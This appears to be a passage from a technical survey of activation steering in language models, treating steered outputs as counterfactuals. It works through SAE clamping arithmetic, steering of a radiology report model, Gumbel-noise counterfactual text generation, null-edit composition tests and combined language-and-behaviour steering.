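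Suppose a feature's activation is 2 and the experimenter wants it to be 10. The function adds 10 − 2 = 8 units of the decoder direction d. An SAE learns separate weights for its encoder and decoder, so adding one unit of d may not raise the activation by one. If each unit raises it by only 0.8, the activation reaches 8.4 instead of 10.

| Edit | Units of d now in the activation beyond the original | Reading |
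|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| Set 2 to 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Set 2 to 10 | 8 | 8.4 |
| Then set back to 2 | 1.6 | 3.28 |

Steering passes the composition test. Setting a value that is already 2 to 2 adds 2 − 2 = 0 units, so the activation stays exactly the same. This holds for any direction and any encoder, because the formula subtracts the encoder's reading from itself.

Effectiveness fails. The 8 units raise the reading by 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, to 8.4, which is 1.6 short of the request.

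Reversibility fails as a result. The encoder now reads 8.4, so the function subtracts 8.4 − 2 = 6.4 units to get back to 2. But the first edit added 8 units, so 1.6 remain, and the encoder reads 2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 3.28 instead of 2.

This round trip measures the feature again before the second edit. Monteiro and colleagues' formula instead gives the second edit the value that the first one requested, which is 10. The second edit would then subtract 8 units and restore the activation perfectly, even though the measured value was never 10. The two versions agree only when the first edit is fully effective. Measuring again is more informative for additive edits, because using the requested value would restore the activation whatever the direction represents.

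Dividing the edit by 0.8 fixes the shortfall. The edit becomes 10 units, which raises the reading by 8, from 2 to 10. Setting the reading back to 2 removes the same 10 units, so the round trip now works too. For the type of SAE described in the first section, the 0.8 is the dot product of the feature's encoder weights with d, so one can compute it without running the model.

Features that read zero are harder to set correctly, and almost all features read zero on any given token. The encoder turns negative sums into zero, so a reading of 0 may come from a sum of −3. If the experimenter wants a reading of 10, the corrected edit adds 12.5 units, which raises the sum by 12.5 × 0.8 = 10, from −3 to 7. The feature then reads 7 instead of 10. To avoid this error, the experimenter has to calculate the edit from the sum before the encoder turns it into zero.

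Even an exact reading may not mean what its label suggests, because the encoder was trained on activations that the model produced on its own, and a strong edit produces a different kind. *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?* similarly reports that running a steering vector itself through an SAE gives a misleading list of features, partly because such vectors lie outside the range of inputs that SAEs are built for. Steering vectors can also point against a feature's direction, which SAE readings can't show because they are never negative. In the worked example, the encoder is used both to set the size of the edit and as the pseudo-oracle that evaluates it, as the predictors were for the X-ray models, so an independent check has to come from the model's output.

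### An early framework for editing activations

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) generalize the clamping procedure in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. An encoder turns an activation into interpretable features, the experimenter edits one of them, and a decoder turns the edited features back into an activation. They call this new activation a counterfactual latent representation, and the text it leads to a counterfactual output.

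The framework covers SAEs and three other methods. The logit lens reads an intermediate activation as if it were the final one, so its features are scores for words in the vocabulary. The tuned lens adds a learned correction to this reading. A probe is a classifier trained to detect one concept. For probes, as for ordinary steering vectors, the edit adds αv.

Bhalla and colleagues set the edited feature to α times the highest value of any feature at each token, because a constant can have very different effects on different tokens and prompts. If the highest value is 6 on one token and 20 on another, α = 1.5 sets the feature to 9 on the first and 30 on the second. With α above 1, the edited feature always has the highest value. Because the new value is relative to the other features, the description "had this topic been the most prominent" fits this edit better than it would fit setting a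 constant.

They measured effects at all three levels: the length of the edit relative to the activation, the probability of words about the topic, and whether the finished text mentioned it. The tests used ten simple topics, such as coffee and yoga, and 210 open-ended prompts on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. Of the edits, the two lenses generally worked best, getting the topic into the text in about 50% to 60% of cases while keeping coherence within one point of the unsteered average. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than any of the edits. Inaccurate labels were a problem for SAEs; for example, a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans.

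These results concern effectiveness. The coherence score covers grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt, so a text can score well even if it shares nothing with what the model would have written without the edit. The word "counterfactual" describes how Bhalla and colleagues produced the output. They did not test whether everything unrelated to the topic stayed the same.

### Steering a radiology model

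Radiology reports make that easier to test because they consist of separate findings, which can be compared between versions. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) steered MAIRA-2, a 2024 Microsoft model that writes the findings section of a report from a chest X-ray. The model can also use a side view, the reason for the examination, and the patient's previous scan and report. Its language model has 32 layers and 7 billion weights.

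They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from the middle of the language model. GPT-4o then described each feature based on examples where it was active or inactive. To grade each description, they asked a language model to use it to predict whether the feature would be active on new examples. Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

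The researchers wanted to test steering at its best, so they began with features whose descriptions scored above 0.85 and added others that were often active, since early trials suggested that these steered better. They then dropped features about low lung volumes and features that described the model's input rather than anything it could write. This left 67 features, with descriptions such as "Detection of pleural effusions on imaging studies."

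They multiplied the feature's decoder direction by 10 and added it at every token, in both the prompt and the report. They used a strength of −10 to try to suppress the concept. They chose these values after trying strengths from 1 to 100, and used them for all 67 features. Khan and colleagues found that the necessary strength varies a lot, so some of the failures may be due to a poor strength for that feature rather than a bad direction.

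GPT-4o compared each steered report with the unsteered one and gave two scores from 0 to 1. The on-target score measured change in the concept, and the off-target score measured change in everything else. A score above 0.1 counted as a change. The instructions for the off-target score were slightly inconsistent, because they described it as how far the rest of the report had "stayed unchanged" but defined 1 as strong change. GPT-4o also received ten scored examples, which probably made the intended scale clear.

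On 7,906 X-ray studies, side effects were more common than intended effects. Even the best feature changed its own concept and nothing else in only 11.3% of reports. The pleural effusion feature changed both its concept and something else in 27.4%. For a few features, including those for rib fractures and scoliosis, more than half of the reports changed in unrelated ways while the concept hardly ever changed. Across all features, the judge found no change in about 35% of cases, although every activation had changed.

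One feature's description was about communicating findings immediately by telephone. Steering with it added a collapsed lung and a second pleural effusion to a report, but no telephone call. The judge scored the steering 0.1 on target and 0.7 off target.

In another report, steering the effusion feature changed "No pleural effusion" to a small effusion on the left. The steered version also mentioned possible atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, where the original had suggested an infection. The judge scored this 1.0 on target and 0.2 off target. Bouzid and colleagues point out that effusion and atelectasis often occur together. If fluid compresses the lung, an ordinary intervention on the fluid should also change the lung, but a one-attribute edit should not. So whether the atelectasis is an error depends on the causal graph, as it did for age and effusion in the X-ray images. Bouzid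 and colleagues add that most off-target changes had no such explanation.

The judge also missed some off-target changes. Steering with a feature for reports without comparisons to earlier scans changed "unchanged" to "unremarkable" in "Cardiomediastinal and hilar silhouettes are unchanged", and the edit received an off-target score of 0.0. But "unremarkable" means the heart outline looks normal, while an unchanged outline can be abnormal, so the edit may have added a clinical claim.

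Steering with the best feature, described as clear lungs without signs of disease, replaced the mention of a new opacity that might be pneumonia with "The lungs are clear." This edit received perfect scores and cleanly changed one attribute. But the X-ray given to the model was unchanged. An image model that removes an opacity shows how the scan would have looked without it. The steered report is at best a counterfactual about the model's reading of the same scan, and taking it as a statement about the patient could be dangerous.

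Bouzid and colleagues hold that steering should change the concept of interest and leave everything else as it was. They do not propose the three counterfactual criteria as a way to judge steering, and their paper uses the word "counterfactual" only once, in a remark about the lack of models that could generate counterfactual examples. Their on-target score comes close to effectiveness, and their off-target score resembles Monteiro and colleagues' checks on attributes that an edit should not change. Bouzid and colleagues ran no null edits or round trips. Their runs at −10 started from the original activations, so they did not undo the runs at +10.

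Still, their data may contain something like a composition test. They note that adding an effusion to a report that already describes effusions on both sides should change nothing, yet the score counts this as a lack of effect. If the edit had named a value, such as "effusion present", these reports would test composition and the reports without an effusion would test effectiveness. The reverse applies at −10, since most reports don't mention most concepts. A classifier for the unsteered reports would be enough to separate the two groups.

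More recently, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* that steering can improve radiology reports without specifying a value. They looked for features that made errors more or less frequent in three report-writing models. They set the harmful features to zero in the SAE's code, doubled the helpful ones, and added a fraction α of the resulting change to the activation. For two of the models α was 0.5, so a harmful feature that contributed 6 units still contributed 3 after the edit, although the requested value was zero. But they had chosen α because it gave good reports on a validation set, and on new X-rays a combined score of agreement with radiologists' reports rose by 5.4%, 7.2% and 17.0% relative to the unsteered models. These gains are evidence of control, but they don't establish whether the steered reports are valid counterfactuals,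 because agreement with a reference report can rise regardless of which parts of the original report change.

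## Holding the randomness of text generation fixed

A steered text can differ from an unsteered one because the edit changed the probabilities of the next words, or because sampling happened to draw different words. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a model's answer that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If we replace "blue" with "purple" and let the model continue, the next sentence might thank the user for asking. But that sentence might also appear if the model continued from "blue" a second time, so it may be due to chance rather than the swap. A counterfactual should keep the kind of remark in the original answer, for example that purple is the colour of lavender.

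Chance can account for a large share of the differences between steered and unsteered text. Suppose the next word is either "he" or "she". The model gives each token a score called a logit, and a token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. With logits of 2.0 for "he" and 1.5 for "she", the probabilities are 62% and 38%. Steering swaps the logits, and so the probabilities. If an experimenter draws one steered word and one unsteered word independently, they differ in 53% of pairs, but two independent unsteered words already differ in 47% of pairs. The experimenter could learn from averages over many samples that "she" has become more likely, but not which texts steering changed.

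### Choosing a word with Gumbel noise

Ravfogel and colleagues separate chance from the model's computation by rewriting the sampling step. The sampler adds a random number g to every token's logit and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = argmax over v of (logitᵥ + gᵥ)

Here v runs over the vocabulary, and argmax gives the token with the largest total. Each g is −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. These numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so the rule picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Each text is therefore as likely as it would be under ordinary sampling, but all the randomness is now in a list of numbers that can be saved and reused.

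Two draws of the noise show what happens to "he" and "she".

| Noise (he, she) | Unsteered totals | Unsteered word | Steered totals | Steered word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3 | 2.1, 1.8 | he | 1.6, 2.3 | she |
| 1.2, 0.1 | 3.2, 1.6 | he | 2.7, 2.1 | he |

The model wrote "he" both times and the edit was the same, but the counterfactuals differ. In the second case, the random draw favoured "he" so strongly that the model would still have written it with the edit.

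Steering turns "he" into "she" in 39% of the cases where the model originally wrote "he". An original "she" always stays, because the edit only makes "she" more likely. In total, 24% of the words change, all because of the edit. After steering, 62% of the words are "she", the same as with fresh samples, so the method agrees with ordinary steering on average and also shows how individual cases change.

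### Inferring the noise from a text

An experimenter who controls the sampler can record the noise. Chatzi and colleagues, who developed the same construction independently, save the state of the random number generator at each token and regenerate the noise from it. In their colour example, starting both runs from the same random seed is not enough, because the inputs differ in length and corresponding tokens get different draws.

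Often only the generated text is available. In that case, Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise with hindsight Gumbel sampling, which follows Pearl's order of abduction, action and prediction.

1. Run the original model over the prompt and the observed text, and note the logits at every position.
2. At each position, draw the winning total. It follows a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of e^logit over all tokens, which is 2.47 in the example. If the draw is 2.1 and the observed word is "he", the noise for "he" was 2.1 − 2.0 = 0.1.
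3. Draw noise for every other token, allowing only values that keep its total below the winner's. For "she", any noise below 0.6 qualifies, such as 0.3.
4. Run the steered model from the same prompt. At each position, add the inferred noise to the new logits, write the token with the highest total, and continue from there. If the new text outlasts the old one, the extra positions need fresh noise.

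The observed text does not determine the noise. Both rows of the table above fit an observed "he", so the procedure draws one of the many possible noise values, in proportion to how likely each was. Repeating the draw gives several counterfactuals of the same text, whereas recorded noise would give only one. If 39% of these counterfactuals contain "she", the probability that the edit would have changed this word is 39%, given the observed text.

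### Side effects of common edits

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to compare several ways of changing a model. They gave GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b 500 openings from Wikipedia, let the models write up to 25 more tokens, and generated a counterfactual for each continuation. They then measured the normalized edit distance between each continuation and its counterfactual, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by length. They concluded that commonly used methods have considerable undesired side effects.

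One test edited the model's weights, rather than steering its activations, to make it place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. The procedure works the same way for both because it only needs the logits before and after the change. Rome appeared in 54.6% of the counterfactuals. The rest aren't necessarily failures of the edit, because raising the logit of "Rome" doesn't have to change every text. Steering towards "she" similarly left "he" in place in the second row of the table.

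They also steered GPT2-XL from men's biographies towards women's. The edit adjusts the activations so that their average and spread match those of the activations the model computes for women's biographies. Some people's professions also changed in the counterfactual biographies. If they had drawn fresh samples, nobody could have attributed such a change in a particular biography to the edit, because a second unsteered run might also have turned a lawyer into a teacher.

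### How one changed word affects the rest

Edit distance is hard to interpret because changing one word can change the words after it. Once "he" has become "she", the logits for later words differ even if the experimenter stops steering at that point. If an edit has a 3% chance of directly changing any given word, it has a 53% chance of changing at least one of 25 words.

Some of the later changes are part of the counterfactual. For example, a biography that now begins with "she" should continue with "her". Others occur because the method stores noise by position. If the new text uses three tokens where the old one used one, every later word shifts two positions. The noise that favoured "hospital" at position 12 now applies at a point in the sentence where "hospital" makes no sense, so the saved noise preserves little of the original text after the shift.

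An experiment without steering suggests how large this effect can be. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) used the openings of Reddit comments as prompts, replaced only the last token of each, and kept the noise fixed. The most probable emotion of the counterfactual continuation differed from that of the original in 32% of cases for GPT2-XL and 37% for Llama-3.2-1B. A steering edit that changes one early word can therefore lead to a change of mood that the steering vector did not cause directly. The total distance counts direct and indirect changes together. To separate them, an experimenter could feed the steered model the original text, so that no change can affect later words, and count the positions where the model's choice differs.

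### Other ways to supply the randomness

The main objection to the method is that a model's probabilities do not determine its counterfactuals. Chatzi and colleagues point out that many combinations of noise and selection rule produce the same probabilities. Each combination can give a different counterfactual text. Ravfogel and colleagues' own distinction between interventions and counterfactuals implies the same limitation.

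One alternative rule needs only one random number between 0 and 1. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains the number. Suppose steering raises the probability of "he" and lowers the probabilities of "she" and "they" equally.

| | he | she | they |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0 to 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.70 to 1 |
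| After steering | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |

If the random number is 0.72, the model writes "they" before steering and "she" afterwards, even though steering did not make "she" more likely relative to "they". The Gumbel rule cannot produce this switch. Steering lowers the totals for both words equally, so if "they" had a higher total than "she" before steering, it still does afterwards, and only "he" can replace it.

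Chatzi and colleagues defend the Gumbel rule because it satisfies counterfactual stability, which means that another token can replace the observed one only if its probability has risen relative to the observed token's. If a model chose A over B with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and an edit changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, the model must still choose A. This is reasonable, since a change that favours A is a poor explanation for a switch to B. But people impose this requirement, and no experiment on the model's outputs could confirm it. It can also fail in practice, because many systems sample only from the most probable tokens, and Chatzi and colleagues note that stability is then no longer guaranteed. An edit may admit a token that was previously excluded, and that token may be chosen because its noise happens to be high.

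When a known program generated the text, that program determines the selection rule, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one. But a counterfactual of one sampled text still depends partly on the sampler. Under the rule with one random number, the switch from "they" to "she" depends on the order in which the programmer listed the tokens, which has nothing to do with what the network computes. Conclusions about the model are therefore safer if they hold under more than one rule or concern the probabilities themselves.

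### The same words or the same meaning

Pona and colleagues raise a different objection, that fixed noise makes the tokens of the original text more likely regardless of what they mean. In their example, a player in a text adventure meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the player meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. The saved noise makes the token "2" more likely, so a cautious player becomes more likely to make the reckless choice.

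Their alternative holds a chosen aspect of the meaning steady. A classifier assigns the original text to a category, such as the profession in a biography. The method infers noise for the category rather than for the tokens, uses it to predict the category after the edit, and then favours steered texts that fit the prediction. It needs only samples from the model. When the gender edit was applied to GPT2-XL on 250 biographies, the most probable profession changed in 4% of cases, compared with 40% with the token noise held fixed. The steered texts used male and female pronouns about as often under both methods, so the stability in profession did not come from undoing the edit.

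The two figures don't show which method is right, because the second method was designed to keep the profession the same. If the steered model writes about nurses more often because it associates nursing with women, the change of profession is a consequence of the edit. Someone checking the edit for side effects needs to see that change, while someone who wants the same biography about a woman would prefer to avoid it. The 4% refers only to the most probable profession in each case, so individual texts may change profession more often. Holding meaning fixed requires deciding which parts of the meaning the edit may alter, much as image models depend on an assumed causal graph.

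### Rewriting students' work

Hindsight sampling needs a text and a model's logits, but the model need not have written the text. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos et al., 2026) applies it to students' summaries and essays. A teacher may want to show a student how their own summary would look with a higher score for organisation, rather than give them someone else's as an example. The system infers the noise as if a language model had written the student's text, changes the prompt to request a new score, and generates a rewrite with the same noise. It does not change the activations.

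They multiply the noise by a number β before adding it to the logits, so that a user can choose how closely the rewrite follows the original. At β = 0 the model always writes its most probable token, and at β = 1 the noise has its full inferred strength. Their main tests used 0.1 for summaries and 0.05 for essays. They measured similarity as one minus the normalized edit distance, and used a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini to grade the rewrites. Agreement between the requested and the awarded score is 1 if perfect and about 0 if no better than chance. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on student work and on pairs of texts with matching and mismatched scores:

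| | Similarity, summaries | Score agreement, summaries | Similarity, essays | Score agreement, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without saved noise | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| With saved noise | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

For summaries, the saved noise brought the rewrites somewhat closer to the originals, with almost no loss of agreement with the requested score. For essays, it more than doubled the similarity but reduced agreement by a third. The trade-off was most extreme for a model trained only to imitate student writing, without the paired texts. With saved noise, its rewritten summaries stayed close to the originals (similarity 0.795) but did not match the requested scores (agreement −0.026).

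The noise alone preserved little of the pupil's text, which the prompt normally included. At β = 1, without the extra training, similarity for summaries was 0.612 with the text in the prompt and 0.331 without it.

Four teachers each compared 50 pairs of rewrites, one from this system and one from a plain request for minimal edits. They found the system's rewrite closer to the pupil's text in 64 comparisons and the other rewrite closer in 39, with 97 ties. They did not find the system's rewrites significantly more useful overall.

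These rewrites are not strictly counterfactuals, even of the model, because scaling the noise by β can change the text when the prompt stays the same. Suppose the pupil wrote "she", the logits are again 2.0 for "he" and 1.5 for "she", and the inferred noise is 0.1 and 1.0. The totals are 2.1 and 2.5, which reproduces "she". With β = 0.1 they become 2.01 and 1.6, so the system writes "he". McNichols and colleagues also say that the results do not describe the pupil. People plan and revise, while the model writes one token after another, and the Gumbel rule is a modelling choice. The study supports using saved noise as an adjustable way to keep a rewrite close to its source, but does not show what the pupil would have written.

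### Always taking the most probable word

Many steering experiments avoid the problem by using greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the token with the highest logit. Without random draws, any difference between two runs comes from the edit, and researchers don't have to choose a noise model.

But greedy decoding gives a counterfactual for only one text per prompt. If a user received a sampled reply containing "she", and the greedy reply contains "he", comparing greedy runs doesn't show how steering would have changed the reply the user saw.

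Greedy decoding also turns gradual changes into sudden ones. In the example with logits of 2.0 and 1.5, steering always changes the greedy word from "he" to "she", although it would change only 39% of sampled cases of "he". If steering had instead moved the logits from 2.0 and 0.5 to 1.5 and 1.0, the greedy word would have stayed "he", although 24% of sampled cases of "he" would have changed. Comparing the probabilities at each position avoids both distortions.

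A small change can still spread through the text under greedy decoding. When the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a tiny edit can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then follows from that choice. A large difference between two greedy outputs may therefore come from a strong edit or from a weak one that reversed a near tie early on.

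## Composition: does an edit that should change nothing change nothing?

Testing composition requires a null edit, one that sets an attribute to the value it already has. For most kinds of steering, arithmetic alone guarantees that some version of the null edit changes nothing, whatever the direction represents. Informative tests take outputs that already have the target value and apply the same edit that people use for steering.

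### Null edits that always succeed

When steering adds a vector v to an activation h, the simplest edit that should change nothing is adding v at strength zero. Every vector passes this test, even a random one, because h + 0v = h. A zero-strength run can still reveal faults in the set-up. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used one to check for differences between the weights the researchers steered and the serving software that had produced the original replies.

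Clamping a feature to its current reading also passes the composition test if the edit adds only the difference between the target value and the reading, as the worked example with readings of 2 and 10 showed. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) steered Gemma 2 this way in *Steering LLMs?*, but they clamped each feature to one value at every token, using values from 100 to 575. A null edit would have to clamp the feature to its own current reading at each token, so passing the test gives little information about clamping every token to 300.

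*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) extends the idea to several directions. Its method splits an activation into an amount of each steering direction plus a remainder, which it leaves unchanged. Adding the same amounts back to the remainder restores the activation exactly.

Projection changes nothing when the activation has no component along the deleted direction, and a second projection never changes the result of the first. Reflection behaves differently. *MidSteer* (2026) describes it as a way to switch a concept to its opposite by subtracting the projection twice:

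h → h − 2(h·u)u

With u = (1, 0), this edit turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4), and applying it again restores (3, 4). If positive values along u stand for formal text and negative ones for informal text, an edit that makes formal text informal will also make informal text formal. Because it flips the tone instead of setting it to a chosen value, it fails composition whenever the text already has the desired tone.

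### What dropping the reconstruction error costs

Some experiments pass on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ and discard the error e = h − ĥ. Setting feature i to the value c then gives

h → ĥ + (c − fᵢ(h))dᵢ = h − e + (c − fᵢ(h))dᵢ

When c equals the current reading, the last term is zero and h − e remains, so the null edit removes everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, measured how much this changes the next-token probabilities. They replaced the activation at one layer at a time in eight small models, the largest of which was Gemma 2 2B, and averaged the KL divergence over layers. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical, and 0.087 when a 50–50 split between two words becomes 70–30. Ordinary SAEs gave values between 0.083 and 0.097. SAEs trained to preserve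 the model's output changed the probabilities less, with values between 0.046 and 0.059.

Kaneko and colleagues chose strengths that changed the probabilities by 0.05 in their main steering experiments. Dropping an ordinary SAE's error at a single layer therefore had a larger effect than the steering, although they measured the two effects on different texts.

They also tested replacement at every layer of GPT-2 Large, with the steering strength at zero. They used transcoders, which predict the next layer's activation from a sparse code for the current one. Ordinary transcoders raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, by 11.8%. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell by 4.3 percentage points. With transcoders trained by their own method, perplexity rose by 6.8% and accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

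Kaneko and colleagues measured the effects of steering against this zero-strength run so that the damage from replacement would not count as an effect of steering. This is a sensible way to compare steering methods, but a counterfactual should be compared with text from the model whose reply someone wants to explain, and the zero-strength text comes from a slightly damaged version of that model. Keeping the error avoids this problem.

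### Null edits of a finished text

For text, the null edit is to regenerate a reply with the unedited model. If the experimenter infers the sampling noise from the original text, as in hindsight sampling, any draw of noise that fits the text reproduces it word for word. At the first position, the same prompt gives the same logits. The inferred noise, added to these logits, always gives the observed token the highest total, so that token is selected again. The second position then has the same preceding text and the same logits, and so on to the end.

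Fresh sampling fails the test almost every time. In the earlier example, two independent draws of "he" or "she" agree 53% of the time, so the chance that they agree on 25 such choices in a row is about one in eight million. Many words in real text are nearly certain, which raises the chance of a match, but a long reply will still hardly ever come out the same twice.

Reusing the saved noise can also show how a faulty null edit changes a particular text. For example, if a null edit drops an SAE's error and this moves the probabilities of two words from 50–50 to 70–30, one word in five changes.

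### Steering towards a behaviour that is already there

In practice, people apply the same vector at the same strength to every prompt, including those where the model would have shown the behaviour anyway. A fixed addition shifts the activation by the same amount wherever it starts, so it overshoots on those prompts. In the earlier example of language steering, the edit that takes the average English text from 1 to 5 would take the average French text from 5 to 9.

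Whether this is a failure depends on which counterfactual the output is meant to represent. If a formality vector makes an already formal reply more formal, the result fits "had the reply been more formal than it was" but not "had the reply been formal", which should have left the reply unchanged.

No published study seems to have systematically measured whether steering a model towards something it already does leaves its output unchanged. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives one example, in which the researchers steered a model along a direction related to whether it obeys the system's instructions or the user's. Without steering, the model already obeyed the user and returned its answer in JSON, a structured data format, as a flat object with one key. When the researchers steered it further towards the user's side, it returned a nested JSON object instead.

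*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) tests a related edit on sign errors in mathematics, such as writing a minus where a plus belongs. The edit removes a direction associated with minus signs at the point where the model writes the sign, and the sign counts as flipped if the other one becomes more probable. At the highest strength, the edit flipped 33 of 84 wrong minuses in determinants and 33 of 61 in integration by parts for Gemma 3 27B. For Phi-4, it flipped only 6 of 173 and 4 of 108, respectively. The edit also broke answers in which the minus had been correct.

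The same data can pass or fail the composition test, depending on which attribute the experimenter says the edit controls. If the edit should make the sign correct, the correct answers it broke are failed null edits. If it should make the sign a plus, a correct minus ought to change, and the null cases are those where the model had already written a plus. In Gemma and Qwen, the edit left these cases unchanged or helped. In Llama it flipped some of them, and in Mistral it flipped some on determinants.

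*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) steered models on 512 arithmetic problems, with correctness as the stated target. Steering toward correctness should leave a correct answer unchanged, so each correct answer that steering made wrong is a failed null edit. The paper compared steering once, before the first arithmetic step, with steering before every step and at further positions. More frequent steering changed more outcomes, but mainly by making more correct answers wrong.

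*MoRFI* (2026) steered models to recover knowledge after fine-tuning and compared the length of its activation edits with the distance they had to cover, measured between the average activations of two fine-tuned versions. For all 12 SAE features tested, the best-performing edit was longer than this distance, by an average factor of 1.93 to 4.09. Knowledge recovery did not seem to suffer, and the paper left a direct measurement of the overshoot to future work. The ratios may exaggerate the overshoot because they ignore direction. For example, an edit four times as long as the required change, with a cosine similarity of 0.25 to it, moves the activations exactly the right distance in the required direction, but also moves them in other directions.

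The remedy for overshooting is to let the edit's strength depend on the activation. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) weakens the edit for activations that already point towards the desired behaviour, and weakens it or turns it off for prompts unlike the examples used to build the steering vector.

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) steers a model using feedback control, the method thermostats use. The target at each layer is the average activation of examples with the behaviour, and steering overshoots when the gap between the current activation and the target reverses direction. A controller that responds only to the current gap adds nothing when the gap is zero, so it passes the null edit test. But controllers often include an integral term, which responds to the sum of past gaps. If the gap was 4 at one layer and 0 at the next,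 the sum is still 4, so the controller still changes the activation.

### Repeated edits and their order

A stricter form of composition concerns sequences of edits. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, propose to check whether an edit made in two stages ends where a direct edit does:

f(f(x, pa, pa₁), pa₁, pa₂) = f(x, pa, pa₂)

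They also suggest comparing edits made one by one with the same edits made all at once. In their own experiments, on image models and simpler data, they report results for the ordinary null edit.

In one of these experiments, the correct counterfactuals were known. Each data point lay on an ellipse, the attribute was the point's angle, and the noise determined the ellipse's size and shape. The counterfactual was the point at another angle on the same ellipse. For the best model, the composition distance was 0.032 after one null edit and 0.618 after 20, so the error grew roughly in proportion to the number of edits. A model with a faulty training procedure had a distance of only 0.063 after one null edit, yet its counterfactual points were off by 47% on average, compared with 0.76% for the best model.

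Clamping can fail the two-stage test. In the worked example from the section on counterfactual functions, each unit of the decoder direction raised the feature's reading by only 0.8. Starting from a reading of 2, clamping directly to 6 adds 4 units. Clamping to 10 first adds 8 units and produces a reading of 8.4. Clamping to 6 then removes 2.4 units, so the two edits add a net 5.6 units instead of 4.

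Fixed additions at the same layer always commute, because h + αv + βw is the same sum in either order, but clamps may not commute. For example, suppose the unit vectors u and w have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and each reading is the activation's projection onto one of them. Both readings start at 0, and the experimenter wants to set both to 4.

| Procedure | Total addition | Reading for u | Reading for w |
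|---|---|---|---|
| u first, then w | 4u + 2w | 5 | 4 |
| w first, then u | 2u + 4w | 4 | 5 |
| Both at once, from the original readings | 4u + 4w | 6 | 6 |

The first clamp also moves the other reading, so the second clamp makes a smaller change. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* avoids this dependence on order by setting the amount of each direction in the activation instead of the position along it. Changing the amount of u then does not change the amount of w.

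Even fixed additions need not commute when they happen at different layers, because the model processes the first before the second is added. For example, suppose a layer doubles positive numbers and leaves others unchanged. Starting from −1, adding 2 before the layer and 3 after it gives 1, then 2, then 5. Adding 3 before and 2 after gives 2, then 4, then 6. Real layers are far more complicated, but their output is also not proportional to their input.

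### Steering language and behaviour together

Two edits that commute can still add up to a change at one layer that is large enough to degrade the model's output. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which applying several vectors at the same layer was destructive and another in which using separate layers worked better. It also reports that *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) combined vectors of constant strength, which worked with well-chosen layers and strengths but not reliably across settings.

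Their own study, from October 2026, is the largest test of combined steering so far. It covers nine models with 2 to 14 billion weights, nine languages and seven behaviours, such as humour, formality and refusal. Each behaviour has two directions (funny or serious, for example), which gives 126 combinations of language and direction. For each attribute, the researchers computed a steering vector at every layer from 900 examples with the attribute and 900 without.

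They compared a constant strength with a gate, a small trained formula that sets the strength at each layer and token from the current activation:

α = w·h + b

Only w and b are trained, on 60 examples. At any one layer, all gates read the activation before any of them changes it, so their order does not matter. But at later layers, each gate reads an activation that the other edits have already altered, so the researchers also trained the gates for each pair of edits together, with both active.

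The score is a harmonic mean of how well the reply shows each attribute and, for most attributes, how relevant it is to the question. One low component lowers this mean sharply. For example, 90, 90 and 30 have a harmonic mean of 54 but an ordinary average of 70.

| Method | One attribute | Language and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 80.3 | 72.4 |
| Constant strength | 74.8 | 49.6 |
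| Gates trained separately | 84.1 | 64.8 |
| Gates trained together | – | 82.5 |

Some loss is expected when a reply has to meet two demands, and prompting lost 8 points. Constant steering lost 25 and separately trained gates lost 19, so edits that work alone interfere with each other when combined. The interference also lowered scores on four multiple-choice knowledge tests. Two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one constant edit and 41.6% with two, compared with about 31% for guessing. With two gates trained together, they scored 63.9%.

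Training the gates together solves the practical problem, but each edit still depends on the order of the edits and on which others are applied with it. In Llama 3.1 8B, separately trained gates had the same sign in 71% of cases, compared with only 39% for gates trained together. The strength that produces German in a humorous reply therefore differs from the strength that produces German alone, so applying the edits one by one can't give the same result as applying them simultaneously.

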